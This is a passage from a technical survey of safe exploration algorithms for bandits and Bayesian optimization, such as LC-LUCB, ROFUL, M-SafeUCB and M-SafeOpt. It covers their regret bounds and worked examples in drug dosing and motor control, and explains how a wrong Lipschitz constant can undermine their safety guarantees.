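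The length of the exploration phase depends on the margin of the best safe action. If this margin is positive, the certified set includes the best safe action once the coefficient estimates are accurate enough, which takes a number of rounds that grows only with log T. The learner then has an ordinary linear bandit problem, with regret of order √T.

If the margin is zero, the best action lies on the edge of the safe set, and the certified set may never include it. After T′ rounds of exploration, the edge of the certified set is off by about 1/√T′, which adds about T/√T′ to the regret over the remaining rounds. Exploration adds about T′. These two terms are equal when T′ = T^(2/3), so the regret is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds this is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The slower rate also applies when the margin is unknown, because there is then no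 way to determine when to stop exploring.

A zero margin is the usual case in dosing, where the best safe dose is often the threshold dose. Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates the margin during exploration and stops exploring early if the margin is clearly positive. This variant did better in simulations with a positive margin, but they do not prove a better rate for it. In another simulation, leaving out the exploration phase made the regret grow much faster.

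### Methods without a separate exploration phase

Later methods reach a regret of order √T even with a zero margin. They use optimistic estimates of benefit and pessimistic estimates of harm in every round.

LC-LUCB, by Pacchiano and colleagues, uses a known safe action x₀ with benefit r₀ and harm c₀. If the learner has not yet certified the best action x* as safe, it can still certify a mixture of x* and x₀ that contains as much of x* as the data allow. The mixture's benefit is lower than that of x* by at most about (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) times the uncertainty about the harm of x*.

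LC-LUCB therefore widens its confidence interval for benefit by the factor

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

which is enough to cover the shortfall. The learner then keeps trying mixtures that lead towards x*, and each trial reduces the uncertainty that prevented it from going further. With r₀ = 0.2, τ = 0.33 and c₀ = 0.13, the factor is 9. If the safe action's harm is 0.28 instead, the factor is 33, and the learner explores much more. The regret bound grows accordingly, as (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T.

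The argument requires every mixture of x₀ and another action to be available. Doses of one drug satisfy this condition, but a list of unrelated treatments does not. LC-LUCB does not need r₀ and c₀ as inputs if it first plays x₀ long enough to estimate them, which adds regret that grows only with log T.

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids the fixed widening factor by treating the problem as a choice of direction. For two drugs, a direction is a ratio, such as two parts of A to one part of B, and the best action in any useful direction is the largest safe amount of that mixture. The paper's algorithm, ROFUL, picks the action with the highest possible benefit among those that could still be safe. It then keeps that action's direction and scales the amount down until it can certify that the action is safe.

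ROFUL's regret is of order d√T/τ. When Hutchinson and colleagues assume a known gap Δ between the best safe action and safe actions in any other direction, a version of ROFUL soon settles on the right direction and then only has to find how far to go in it. This lowers the regret to order d²/Δ + √T. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,000 with d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for d√T. A separate algorithm for a finite number of directions has regret of order √(dT), or about 3,200.

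*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) presents two randomized algorithms. S-COLTS picks an action using randomly perturbed estimates, then scales it towards a known safe action, which keeps every round safe with high probability. E-COLTS requires only that some action with a positive safety margin exists, not that it is known, so it cannot guarantee safety in every round.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

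| Method | Regret | Needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | √T with a known positive margin at the best action, otherwise T^(2/3) | limit on the coefficients, matrix linking loss to harm |
| LC-LUCB | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T | safe action, limit on the coefficients |
| ROFUL | d√T/τ | limit on the coefficients, safe zero action |
| S-COLTS | (1 + Δ₀/Γ₀)·√(d³T) | safe action |

In the last row, Δ₀ is the difference in benefit between the best action and the safe action, and Γ₀ is the safe action's margin.

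LC-LUCB and ROFUL improve on Safe-LUCB partly because they observe the harm of each action, which Safe-LUCB does not. Pacchiano and colleagues note that their rate carries over to Safe-LUCB's problem only in special cases. Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can beat T^(2/3) on that problem when the margin is zero.

### A known dose curve and unknown patients

A response need not be a straight line for its form to help. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that earlier studies have established how the effect of a drug rises with the dose, but that its strength varies from patient to patient. Let φ(a) be the known curve. It increases strictly from φ(0) = 0 to φ(1) = 1. A patient with test results X who receives dose a experiences a harm of

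C = φ(a)·(μ·X + noise),

where the learner does not know the coefficients μ. Benefit follows the same form with its own coefficients. The curve may be almost flat in places, since the learner knows where the flat parts are.

As in the opening section, the constraint limits the harm that each patient experiences. For this model, Dragazis and Pacchiano's Lemma 1 states that C stays at or below τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

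φ(a)·(μ·X + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ is the scale of the noise inside the brackets. C can exceed τ only if that noise exceeds κ√(2 log(1/δ)), which has probability at most δ.

Suppose τ = 0.33, κ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a patient's μ·X is 0.5. A limit on mean harm would allow φ(a) up to 0.66, while Lemma 1 allows only 0.41. If φ(a) = a², the maximum doses are 0.81 and 0.64.

For the first patient, the learner calculates the largest harm the model allows from known limits on μ and X. If μ·X can be at most 1, every dose with φ(a) up to 0.25 is safe from the start, so no doctor has to supply a safe dose. The learner then fits μ to the observed harms divided by φ(a), and always uses the most harmful coefficients that fit the data. If the treatment might benefit the patient, the learner gives the largest dose that passes the test in Lemma 1. Otherwise it gives none.

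The regret is of order d√T, where d is the number of test results, with a factor that grows as τ shrinks. The regret does not depend on δ, because the benchmark is also subject to the stricter constraint, so the bound leaves out the benefit that patients lose under that constraint. In the example, φ(a) falls by 38%, from 0.66 to 0.41, and mean benefit falls by the same percentage.

In the experiments, realised harm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at all ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1. With a baseline that limits only mean harm, it did so in 24% of rounds at the lowest threshold and 13% at the highest. This difference mainly shows the effect of the choice of constraint, because the baseline does not guarantee a limit on realised harm. With symmetric noise, a dose whose mean harm equals the limit will produce realised harm above it half the time.

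Dragazis and Pacchiano also used data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the benefit and temperature as the harm. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated its coefficients as the true values when testing the algorithm, so the test cannot show whether the linear model is right. They leave clinical tests to future work.

This model relies heavily on the assumption that the noise shrinks along with the dose, so that dividing by φ(a) leaves the same amount of noise at every positive dose. A trial at a hundredth of the full dose then gives as much information about μ as a trial at the full dose. If a blood test has a fixed measurement error, as in the model of Wang and colleagues, dividing by a small φ(a) would magnify that error, and low doses would give very little information.

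### Which constraints can a learner learn safely?

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) ask which assumptions about harm allow both low regret and stage-wise safety. The learner starts with a set of safe actions and a class of candidate constraint functions that includes the true one. In each round it discards the candidates that no longer fit the data. An action is certainly safe if it is within the limit under every remaining candidate, and possibly safe if it is within the limit under at least one.

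An ordinary learning algorithm recommends a possibly safe action. A second rule, the mapping, replaces it with one that is certainly safe. For a given exchange rate κ, the complexity of a round is

V_κ = (loss added by the replacement) − κ × (disagreement about the replacement's harm).

Disagreement is the difference between the highest and lowest harm that the remaining candidates predict. V_κ is zero or negative if the replacement loses little reward, or if trying it would remove enough disagreement to make up for the loss. Regret is at most the sum of V_κ over all rounds, plus κ times a term for learning the constraint, plus the regret of the ordinary algorithm, plus a term of order √T for randomness.

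Regret depends on the eluder dimension of the function class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action's harm can be reliably predicted from the harms of the earlier ones. For linear functions in d dimensions, the eluder dimension is about d, and regret over T rounds is of order d√T.

Linear constraints are learnable because any replacement that adds loss also gives information about harm. Suppose the learner scales a recommended action down to a fraction γ of its size, where the highest predicted harm equals τ. At least one candidate predicts harm of at most τ for the full action and so, by linearity, at most γτ for the scaled action. The candidates' predictions for the scaled action, which the learner tries, therefore differ by at least (1 − γ)τ. The added loss is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so a fixed κ of order 1/τ ensures that V_κ is never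 positive. The regret is then of order d√T/τ, as for ROFUL. The same argument works if harm is a known increasing function of a linear quantity, but κ grows when part of that function's curve is nearly flat.

For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate constraints differ by at least Δ₀ on some action in the seed. The learner can then identify the true constraint without leaving the seed, and κ is at most 1/Δ₀. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the seed dose has the same effect in both worlds, so Δ₀ is zero.

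A small eluder dimension does not guarantee that the learner can safely move beyond the seed. Suppose harm is μ·x, where μ is an unknown vector of length at most 1, the limit is zero, and the seed contains only the zero action. This class has a small eluder dimension, but every nonzero action is unsafe under some candidate μ. The zero action has zero harm under every candidate, so playing it rules none of them out, and the learner can never safely try anything else. With a positive limit τ, every action of length up to τ would be safe, and the learner could start with those.

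The lower bound shows that no algorithm that is safe in every round can have regret that grows more slowly than T if, for some κ, the long-run average of V_κ stays above zero under every mapping. The proof identifies a set of safe actions that the learner cannot safely leave. Even if the learner knows the harm of every action in the set exactly, for each action outside it, some remaining candidate still predicts harm above the limit. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by c, the learner's regret is at least cT. The motor with a resonance between speeds 2 and 4 is an example under a Lipschitz bound.

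This obstacle comes from requiring safety in every round. If the total violation only has to grow more slowly than T, Sridharan and Yoo's learner can play the possibly safe actions and needs no mapping.

For general classes, the upper bound shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, but Sridharan and Yoo give practical algorithms for linear constraints. Their learner sees after each round how well every action would have performed, although it observes harm only for the action it tried. In a dose trial, nobody sees how well a patient would have done on another dose. Sridharan and Yoo leave open the case where the learner sees only how well its chosen action performed.

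## How much does one monotone variable help when there are many variables?

Engineers and doctors rarely know how the response depends on every setting, but they may know that increasing one of the settings always makes an action more dangerous. For example, two drugs given together may interact in complicated ways, while toxicity still rises with the dose of the first. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, study how much a learner gains from knowing one such setting.

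They write an action as (s, x), where the *safety variable* s runs from 0 to 1 and x stands for all the other settings. They assume that

- harm g(s, x) never falls as s rises, whatever x is,
- the action (0, x) is safe for every x, and
- g has an RKHS norm of at most B, which makes it smooth in both s and x.

Harm may otherwise rise and fall with x in any way. In a dose trial, s could be the dose and x the patient's age. For a robot, s could be the speed of a movement and x the controller's other parameters. SafeBAI-Monotonic also combined a monotone dose with a choice between drugs, but it learned about each drug separately. Here, the learner can use evidence at one value of x to learn about nearby values.

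### Why every safe action is reachable

Extra damping would have let the learner get past the motor's resonance between speeds 2 and 4. With a safety variable s, the learner can always get around such an obstacle by lowering s to 0, changing x, and raising s again.

At each x, the safe values of s form one range starting at 0, as with a single drug, so no unsafe gap can block the learner as it raises s again. Since g is continuous, the learner can raise s in small steps and reach every safe action, up to the accuracy of its measurements.

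The argument also assumes that (0, x) is safe for every x. Otherwise, the learner would have to certify a path from one x to another, and an unsafe stretch could block it. This is easy to accept when x is a patient's age, since a zero dose should harm nobody. But if x is the dose of a second drug, the assumption requires every available dose of that drug to be safe on its own.

### M-SafeUCB

In the 2022 paper, the same function measures both harm and reward, so the learner wants actions whose harm is as close to the limit as possible. This fits the search for a maximum tolerated dose, where doctors expect a drug's benefit and toxicity to rise together. The paper's algorithm is called M-SafeUCB.

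1. It fits a Gaussian process model to the outcomes so far and computes the upper bound u(s, x) = μ(s, x) + β_t·σ(s, x) for every action, using the multiplier β_t from the section on Gaussian processes.
2. For each x, it takes the largest s with u(s, x) = τ as its candidate. If the upper bound exceeds τ at every s, the candidate is s = 0. If the upper bound is below τ at every s, the whole range is safe and x has no candidate in this round.
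3. It tries the candidate with the largest standard deviation σ.
4. After the last round, it takes the lowest upper bound that each action had in any round. For each x, it finds the largest s at which this lowest bound is at most τ, and it reports every s up to that value as safe.

The model does not assume monotonicity, so its upper bound on harm may exceed τ at some s below the candidate. The learner can ignore this because harm at a lower s cannot exceed harm at the candidate.

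For example, suppose τ = 0.33, the multiplier is 3, and the learner is looking for the highest safe dose at three ages.

| Age | Candidate dose | Predicted toxicity | Standard deviation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 0.33 |

M-SafeUCB gives dose 0.10 to a patient aged 70. All three candidates have the same upper bound, so the most uncertain one also has the lowest predicted toxicity. Losalka and Scarlett point out that a learner that chose the certified action with the highest upper bound might keep to a small range of ages. Choosing the most uncertain candidate prevents this.

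M-SafeUCB chooses both x and s, which in a trial would mean choosing whom to recruit. When patients arrive without being selected, the learner has to take their age as given. Losalka and Scarlett describe a version that chooses only the remaining settings, but they do not prove a separate guarantee for it.

### Regret against the threshold

The regret of a round is τ − g(s_t, x_t), the margin of the action tried. Measuring regret against the threshold τ makes sense because the best safe action has a value of exactly τ. Losalka and Scarlett assume that at least one action exceeds the threshold, and since g is continuous, it must pass through τ as s rises from 0 to that action's value of s. If every action were well below the threshold, this regret would grow in proportion to T however well the learner did.

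Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order β_T·√(T·γ_T). The proof has three steps.

- The upper bound of the action tried is at least τ, because M-SafeUCB chooses it from the candidates.
- The true harm is at most 2β_t·σ below the upper bound, so the regret of the round is also at most 2β_t·σ.
- The standard deviations of the actions tried add up to at most about 2√(T·γ_T), because each trial of an uncertain action provides information and γ_T limits the total.

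With the values used earlier for SafeOpt (σ = 0.5, δ = 0.01, a norm bound of 1 and γ_T = 20), the multiplier is about 4.6. After a million rounds, the bound is about 82,000, or 0.08 per round. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.8 per round, which is useless if harm is a probability and τ = 0.33.

A learner can easily achieve low regret by keeping to one age x and raising the dose s until harm is close to the limit. This gives no information about the safe dose at any other age, so Losalka and Scarlett prove a second theorem that covers all values of x together.

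### Finding the whole safe boundary

According to the second theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action that M-SafeUCB reports as safe is safe, and every safe action it leaves out has harm within ε of the threshold, where

ε = 2β_T·√(8γ_T/T).

The example with three ages shows why. The widest interval belongs to age 70 and has a width of 0.24, so the toxicity of every candidate is within 0.24 of the limit. For each age, the dose that M-SafeUCB finally reports is at least as high as the candidate in every round, so by monotonicity its toxicity is at least as close to the limit. The final error is therefore no larger than the widest interval in each round, and so no larger than the average of these widths over all rounds, which shrinks at the rate in the theorem.

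The theorem measures the error in harm, not in s. If toxicity is nearly flat just below the limit, M-SafeUCB may report a maximum dose far below the true one and still satisfy the theorem. When the reward is the same function as toxicity, this gap doesn't matter, because the missed doses would add almost no reward.

SafeOpt's theorem multiplies the number of rounds by the size of the reachable safe set. M-SafeUCB's bound does not contain this factor and also holds for a continuous range of x. On a grid of 200 values of s and 200 of x, up to 40,000 actions are reachable. With the values above and ε = 0.1, SafeOpt's theorem could require more than 8 billion rounds, while M-SafeUCB's requires about 1.3 million.

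SafeOpt's proof restarts its count of trials whenever the certified set grows, which introduces the factor. M-SafeUCB's proof avoids it by keeping a single count, because the candidates already lie on the edge of the certified set for every x and each trial therefore contributes to the final accuracy.

Much of the difference between the two bounds may nevertheless arise because SafeOpt's theorem is loose. Losalka and Scarlett note that a learner that accurately knows the harm of one action should be able to certify a whole neighbourhood around that action. The number of trials should then depend on L, not on how finely the grid divides the range.

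The saving in computation does not depend on the proofs. To find expanders, a learner must consider how each certified action could affect each uncertified one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes this as computationally demanding and uses an approximation based on the boundary instead. If the learner has certified half of the 40,000 actions, there are 400 million pairs to consider, whereas M-SafeUCB needs only the 40,000 upper bounds. In Losalka and Scarlett's experiments, SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computation, even with techniques to speed it up.

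With many variables, however, searching over every x also becomes impractical. Losalka and Scarlett suggest using a general-purpose optimiser or considering only 500 or 1,000 random values of x in each round, but their guarantees do not cover these shortcuts.

More variables also require more data, because they increase γ_T. For the Gaussian kernel with d variables, the usual bound on γ_T grows as (log T)^(d+1). After a million rounds, log T is about 14, so each additional variable multiplies this expression by about 14. One monotone variable removes the unsafe gaps and the factor for the size of the safe set, but the learner still has to learn how harm depends on the other variables.

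### A factor that may be unnecessary

The multiplier β_T grows roughly as √γ_T, so M-SafeUCB's regret bound grows as γ_T·√T. Without a safety constraint, some algorithms achieve √(T·γ_T), which is close to the best possible for common kernels. The 2022 paper does not establish whether a safe learner can match this. Those algorithms use only a few large batches of trials, so a safe learner using the same approach could not confidently extend its certified set until the end of each batch. Losalka and Scarlett suspect that this may be too infrequent for the learner to find the boundary.

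Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, explain that the extra factor arises because the learner uses past outcomes to choose its next action. Its choices therefore depend on past noise, and confidence intervals must be wider to remain valid. If the choices did not depend on the noise, the intervals would be valid with a multiplier that does not grow with γ_T.

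Their remedy is to split every outcome in two. After observing an outcome y, the learner draws artificial noise ξ with the same variance as the real noise and records y + ξ and y − ξ. If the real noise is normal, the errors in the two records are independent, although each has twice the original variance. The learner uses the first record to choose actions and the second to compute narrower confidence intervals.

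With 40,000 actions, a norm bound of 1 and δ = 0.01, Takeno and colleagues' formulas give a multiplier of 6.6 for the narrower intervals. The ordinary multiplier is 8.0 when γ_T = 20 and 21 when γ_T = 200. The reduction at γ_T = 20 is small enough for the extra noise to cancel it, but the reduction at γ_T = 200 is substantial.

The method does not carry over directly to safe learning, because a safe learner uses its confidence intervals to decide which actions it may try. If it computed them from the second record, its choices would depend on the noise in that record, and the intervals would no longer be valid. Takeno and colleagues do not consider safety constraints, so their result does not answer the question about M-SafeUCB.

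### Simulations of M-SafeUCB

Losalka and Scarlett compared M-SafeUCB with SafeOpt and PredVar on four kinds of problem. PredVar always tries the certified action with the most uncertain outcome.

- **Toxicity by dose and age.** Toxicity was 1/(1 + e^(−5·dose·age)), with doses from 0 to 1, a rescaled age from 0 to 2 and a limit of 0.9. The highest safe dose was about 0.22 at age 2 and 0.44 at age 1, and every dose was safe below age 0.44.
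- **Two oscillating functions.** One was (1 + s)(1 + cos 10x) with a limit of 2. At the peaks of the cosine only s = 0 is safe, while every s is safe wherever the cosine is negative, so the boundary swings across the whole range. The other was s(eˣ·sin 10x + sin 5x + 5)/3, with the same limit.
- **A pendulum.** The learner chose the starting angle and the strength of a single push. The best outcome was for the pendulum to come to rest upright, and swinging past that position counted as unsafe.
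- **A function of three variables.** This was s² + x₁² + x₂², with a limit of 2.

In the toxicity problem, all the algorithms stayed within the limit and found the safe region about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret, and PredVar had higher regret. On the oscillating functions, SafeOpt did about as well as M-SafeUCB when its estimate of L was good, and worse when the estimate was too small. SafeOpt also closely matched M-SafeUCB's regret on the pendulum, though it needed much more computation. The results with three variables were similar, except that PredVar's results varied more between runs.

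Losalka and Scarlett stress that they mainly wanted to study the benefits of monotonicity, particularly in theory, and not to outperform existing algorithms. Their experiments support the modest conclusion that a learner can find the boundary of these functions without searching for expanders.

The experiments do not test the confidence bounds much. Observations of the artificial functions contained no noise, and Losalka and Scarlett fixed the bounds' multiplier at 5 or 10 instead of using the theoretical value. The toxicity model is also artificial, since its toxicity at dose 0 is 0.5, as in the simulation by Wang and colleagues.

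### When the most dangerous safe action is not the best

M-SafeUCB also works when benefit differs from toxicity, as long as both rise with s. For each x, the best safe dose is still the highest safe dose, so the learner can run the algorithm on toxicity alone. If benefit peaks at an intermediate dose, the learner could first find the whole boundary and then search below it, much as StageOpt does, but it may lose much reward in the first stage.

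*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) studies the case where harm g still rises with s, but the reward f is a separate function that may rise and fall with every variable. In a trial of two drugs, for example, toxicity may rise with the dose of the first while too much of either reduces the benefit.

Extending the certified set usually lowers reward, because the learner has to try actions at its edge, even poor ones. When harm and reward are the same function, the edge is also where the reward is highest. When they differ, the edge may contain many poor actions, and SafeOpt still explores all of it. Suppose a high dose of the second drug reduces each patient's benefit by 0.3, whatever the dose of the first. Using 1,000 patients to find the safe dose of the first drug at that dose of the second adds at least 300 to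 the regret, and the result is of no use.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* instead samples the seed until there is enough data to judge the actions outside it. Losalka and Scarlett argue that this suits responses with a simple form, such as a line or a polynomial. With a Matérn kernel, a popular choice that allows rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel, harm can be zero throughout the seed and have bumps elsewhere. Some of these bumps may be safe and others unsafe, and no amount of data from the seed can show which are which.

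### Discarding values of x

The 2024 algorithm, M-SafeOpt, avoids useless expansion by showing that some values of x cannot contain the best action. For this it needs two constants. Harm must rise by at least m per unit of s, and reward may rise by at most L_f per unit of s. (The paper writes L′_g for m.)

Let s_x be the largest certified s at some x. By the same reasoning as in the comparison of drugs, the reward at any safe action above s_x is at most

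u_f(s_x, x) + L_f·(τ − ℓ(s_x, x))/m,

where u_f is the upper bound on reward and ℓ is the lower bound on harm. M-SafeOpt discards x if this value and the upper bounds on reward at the certified actions are all too low to match some other certified action.

For example, suppose some certified action helps at least 55% of patients. At a certain dose x of the second drug, the learner has certified doses of the first drug up to 0.4, and each of these helps at most 45% of patients. At dose 0.4, the toxicity is at least 0.25 and the benefit is at most 35%. With τ = 0.33, m = 0.5 and L_f = 1, the safe range can extend at most 0.16 beyond 0.4, so any safe dose above 0.4 helps at most 51% of patients. Since this is also below 55%, the learner can discard x without finding the highest safe dose of the first drug there.

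In each round, M-SafeOpt considers up to two actions for every remaining x. One is the certified action with the highest upper bound on reward. The other is the action at the edge, included only if the bound above shows that going further could yield a better reward than the learner has already secured. M-SafeOpt then tries whichever of these actions has the widest confidence interval, counting intervals for harm only at the edge.

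### What M-SafeOpt guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of M-SafeOpt is of order

(1 + L_f/m)·(β_g·√(T·γ_g) + β_f·√(T·γ_f)),

where β_g and γ_g are the multiplier and information gain for harm after T rounds, and β_f and γ_f are those for reward. The benchmark is the best safe action overall. M-SafeOpt could also start from an ordinary safe seed if (0, x) were not safe for every x, but it might then be able to compete only with the best reachable action.

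The ratio L_f/m converts uncertainty about harm into lost reward. If the interval for harm at the edge of the safe range has width w, that range may extend w/m further, and the reward there may be higher by L_f·w/m. The proof bounds each round's regret by (8 + 6L_f/m) times half the width of the interval M-SafeOpt chose. With L_f = 1, this factor is 20 for m = 0.5 and 608 for m = 0.01.

The bound is weak for runs of realistic length. With m = 0.5 and the earlier values for both harm and reward, the proof bounds the regret after a million rounds at about 1.7 million, although the regret cannot exceed a million if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does establish that the average regret tends to zero if the information gain grows slowly enough. For the Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 that Losalka and Scarlett use in their experiments, the standard multiplier ensures this only with fewer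 than five variables. They note that newer confidence bounds remove this restriction.

M-SafeOpt also compares the widths of its intervals for harm and benefit directly. SafeOpt has the same weakness, which StageOpt was designed to avoid. Losalka and Scarlett offer a version that multiplies the width for harm by L_f/m to express it in units of reward. This improves the bound to β_f·√(T·γ_f) + (L_f/m)·β_g·√(T·γ_g), but makes the algorithm depend more heavily on L_f and m.

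Some such limits on the slopes are unavoidable, for the reasons given in the comparison of drugs. Even a strictly rising curve such as g = s² has no positive lower bound m on its slope, because the slope is zero at s = 0.

### A good dose for every patient

Doctors may want the best safe dose at every age, not just at the age where the drug works best. For this purpose, Losalka and Scarlett change M-SafeOpt so that it never discards a value of x. It still avoids useless expansion, because it considers the edge at a given age only if a higher dose might work better *at that age*.

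Losalka and Scarlett measure the learner's performance in two ways. The first compares each dose given with the best safe dose for the same age, but a learner could score well by treating only one age group. The second takes the learner's current best guess for every age and counts the error at the age where the guess is worst. A learner could score well on this one by experimenting widely, because the doses it gives don't count. Losalka and Scarlett prove that both totals satisfy the same bound as M-SafeOpt's ordinary regret, so the doses given and the guesses for every age both improve.

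If reward also rises with s, the best dose at each age is the highest safe one. The learner can then ignore f and choose using only its uncertainty about harm. This essentially turns the algorithm back into M-SafeUCB, and the learner no longer needs to know m or L_f.

### Simulations of M-SafeOpt

Losalka and Scarlett compared M-SafeOpt with PredVar and with Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt, adapted to use the monotone variable. In a simulated trial of two drugs, toxicity rose with both doses, while benefit peaked at about 38% with doses of 0.25 of the first drug and 0.5 of the second. A second test used a reward function with three peaks, one of them in the unsafe region.

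M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe action in either test, and its average regret fell towards zero. In the drug trial, it soon stopped trying doses of the second drug between 1 and 2. SafeOpt kept returning to poor actions near the edge, and PredVar explored the whole safe region. Both did well when judged by the errors of their best guesses, a measure that does not penalize exploration. The boundary M-SafeOpt found differed from the true one in places because the algorithm did not extend the certified set where the reward was poor.

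M-SafeOpt also did better on a problem with three variables, but its regret was similar to SafeOpt's on a version of the pendulum problem with noisy measurements and a limit on the pendulum's speed. All the tests used a fixed multiplier of 3, and only the pendulum test included noise. The dose-finding paper *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* has since cited both of Losalka and Scarlett's papers.

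Losalka and Scarlett gave M-SafeOpt an advantage by calculating m and L_f from the true functions, which nobody could do in a real trial, so they repeated some tests with wrong values. When they made L_f two or five times too large and m too small by the same factor, M-SafeOpt discarded less and its regret fell more slowly. With errors of up to a factor of ten in the other direction, its regret fell faster, but the theorem no longer applied and the algorithm could have discarded the best x. To guard against this, their implementation reconsiders every discarded x in each round. Neither error makes M-SafeOpt less safe, because it does not use m or L_f to certify actions.

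## What happens when the smoothness constant is wrong or unknown?

Unlike the slope limits in M-SafeOpt, the Lipschitz constant L enters every certificate, so a wrong value can cost more than reward.

### An L that is too large or too small

In the motor example, vibration is 0.5a at speed a and the limit is 1, so the fastest safe speed is 2. Any L of at least 0.5 is valid. Without noise, each step multiplies the remaining distance to speed 2 by 1 − 0.5/L.

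| Assumed L | First speed after 0 | Steps to get within 0.01 of speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 51 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | first step breaks the limit |

At speed 2.5 the vibration is 1.25, a quarter above the limit.

A large L increases the number of trials even more when measurements are noisy. Under the earlier schedule, the learner narrows its interval to half the margin before each step. Getting within 0.01 of speed 2 then takes about 3 million trials with L = 1 and about 17 million with L = 5. A large L may also make some safe settings unreachable. If the motor has settings only at multiples of 0.1, each step requires a margin of at least 0.5 when L = 5. The margin at speed 1.1 is 0.45, so the learner stops there, whereas with L = 1 it reaches 1.9.

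Noise can hide the fact that L is too small. Suppose the learner assumes L = 0.4 and its upper bound on vibration at speed 0 is still 0.3. The rule then certifies speeds up to 1.75, all of which are safe. Once further trials push the bound below 0.2, the rule also certifies speeds above 2, which are unsafe. A run of safe trials is therefore weak evidence that L is right.

Setting L too low does not always cause a violation. If vibration climbs steeply from 0 to 0.3 and then levels off, a learner may underestimate the steep part but still never come near the limit.

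### Why data cannot supply L

Two exact measurements give a lower bound on L, because the change in harm divided by the distance between the two actions can't exceed L. No finite number of measurements gives an upper bound. Suppose the learner has measured the motor's vibration at speeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.5, and every value fits 0.5a. The motor might still have a narrow resonance at speed 1.25, where vibration rises from 0.62 to 1.4 within 0.01 and falls back just as fast. The slope there would be 78, but the measurements would be the same. If the learner measured at more speeds, a resonance could still go undetected, though it would have to be narrower and steeper.

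With noise, even the lower bound takes many trials to estimate. To find the slope between two speeds 0.1 apart to within 0.1, the learner needs the average at each speed to be accurate to within 0.005, which takes about 106,000 trials per speed. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that the trials used to estimate L must themselves be safe. The steepest part of the curve may lie outside the certified set, where the learner cannot run trials.

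The learner can compute an upper bound on L if it also assumes that the slope changes by at most M per unit of speed. Somewhere between two neighbouring measured speeds, the slope equals the measured rate of change, here 0.5. Elsewhere in that gap, it can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.1·M, so with M = 2 the slope between the measured speeds is at most 0.7. But the learner needs to know M, and a narrow enough resonance between the measurements would violate this assumption too.

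L therefore has to come from outside the data. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An engineer whose simulation never shows a slope above 0.6 might set L = 1 to leave a margin for error. That margin protects the motor only if the true slope never exceeds 1, and the engineer has to judge whether the simulation is accurate enough to assume so.

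### What it costs when only reward is at stake

If no action can do harm, a wrong L is a much smaller problem. For the grid method in one dimension, with a million rounds and a true L of 1, the best grid has 100 points. The learner then loses about 10,000 to the gaps between points and another 10,000 while comparing them. If it assumes L = 1/8, it uses 25 points and loses 40,000 to the gaps and 5,000 to comparison. If it assumes L = 8, it uses 400 points and loses 2,500 to the gaps and 20,000 to comparison. An eightfold error therefore raises the total loss from 20,000 to at most 45,000.

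*Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) shows how a learner can match the best regret, as a function of both L and T, without knowing L. The algorithm first estimates L by trying actions spread across the whole range. The analysis assumes a limit on how fast the slope changes, like M above. A safe learner could not use this method, because it starts by trying actions everywhere.

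Not knowing the *type* of smoothness increases regret more than not knowing the constant L. Suppose rewards satisfy |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ L·d(a, a′)^α, where α = 1 is the Lipschitz case and a smaller α allows rougher functions. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-Armed Bandits*, proved that no algorithm can achieve the best rate for every α unless it knows α. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, calculated how much worse the rate must be. In one dimension, an algorithm with regret of T^(2/3) for α = 1 can guarantee no better than T^(7/9) for α = 1/2, where an algorithm that knows α achieves T^(3/4). After a million rounds, that is about 46,000 instead of 32,000, ignoring constants. This is a moderate loss of reward, whereas a safe learner with the wrong L may violate a safety constraint.

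### SafeOpt with rules of thumb

SafeOpt's guarantee also needs valid confidence intervals, but implementations have set the multiplier β_t by rules of thumb. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that uses constants of 2, 3 and 4, and they tested a constant of 2.

One experiment used 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, a Gaussian process with the correct kernel was fitted to each of 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations. On average, the function left its confidence interval somewhere in 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the failure rate varied widely between functions. Some of these failures may come from the experiment's design. As the paper describes it, the observations came from the interval [0, 1], but the confidence intervals were checked over [−2, 2]. Far from any data, the model's interval is ±2, and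 a function with norm 10 can be as large as 10.

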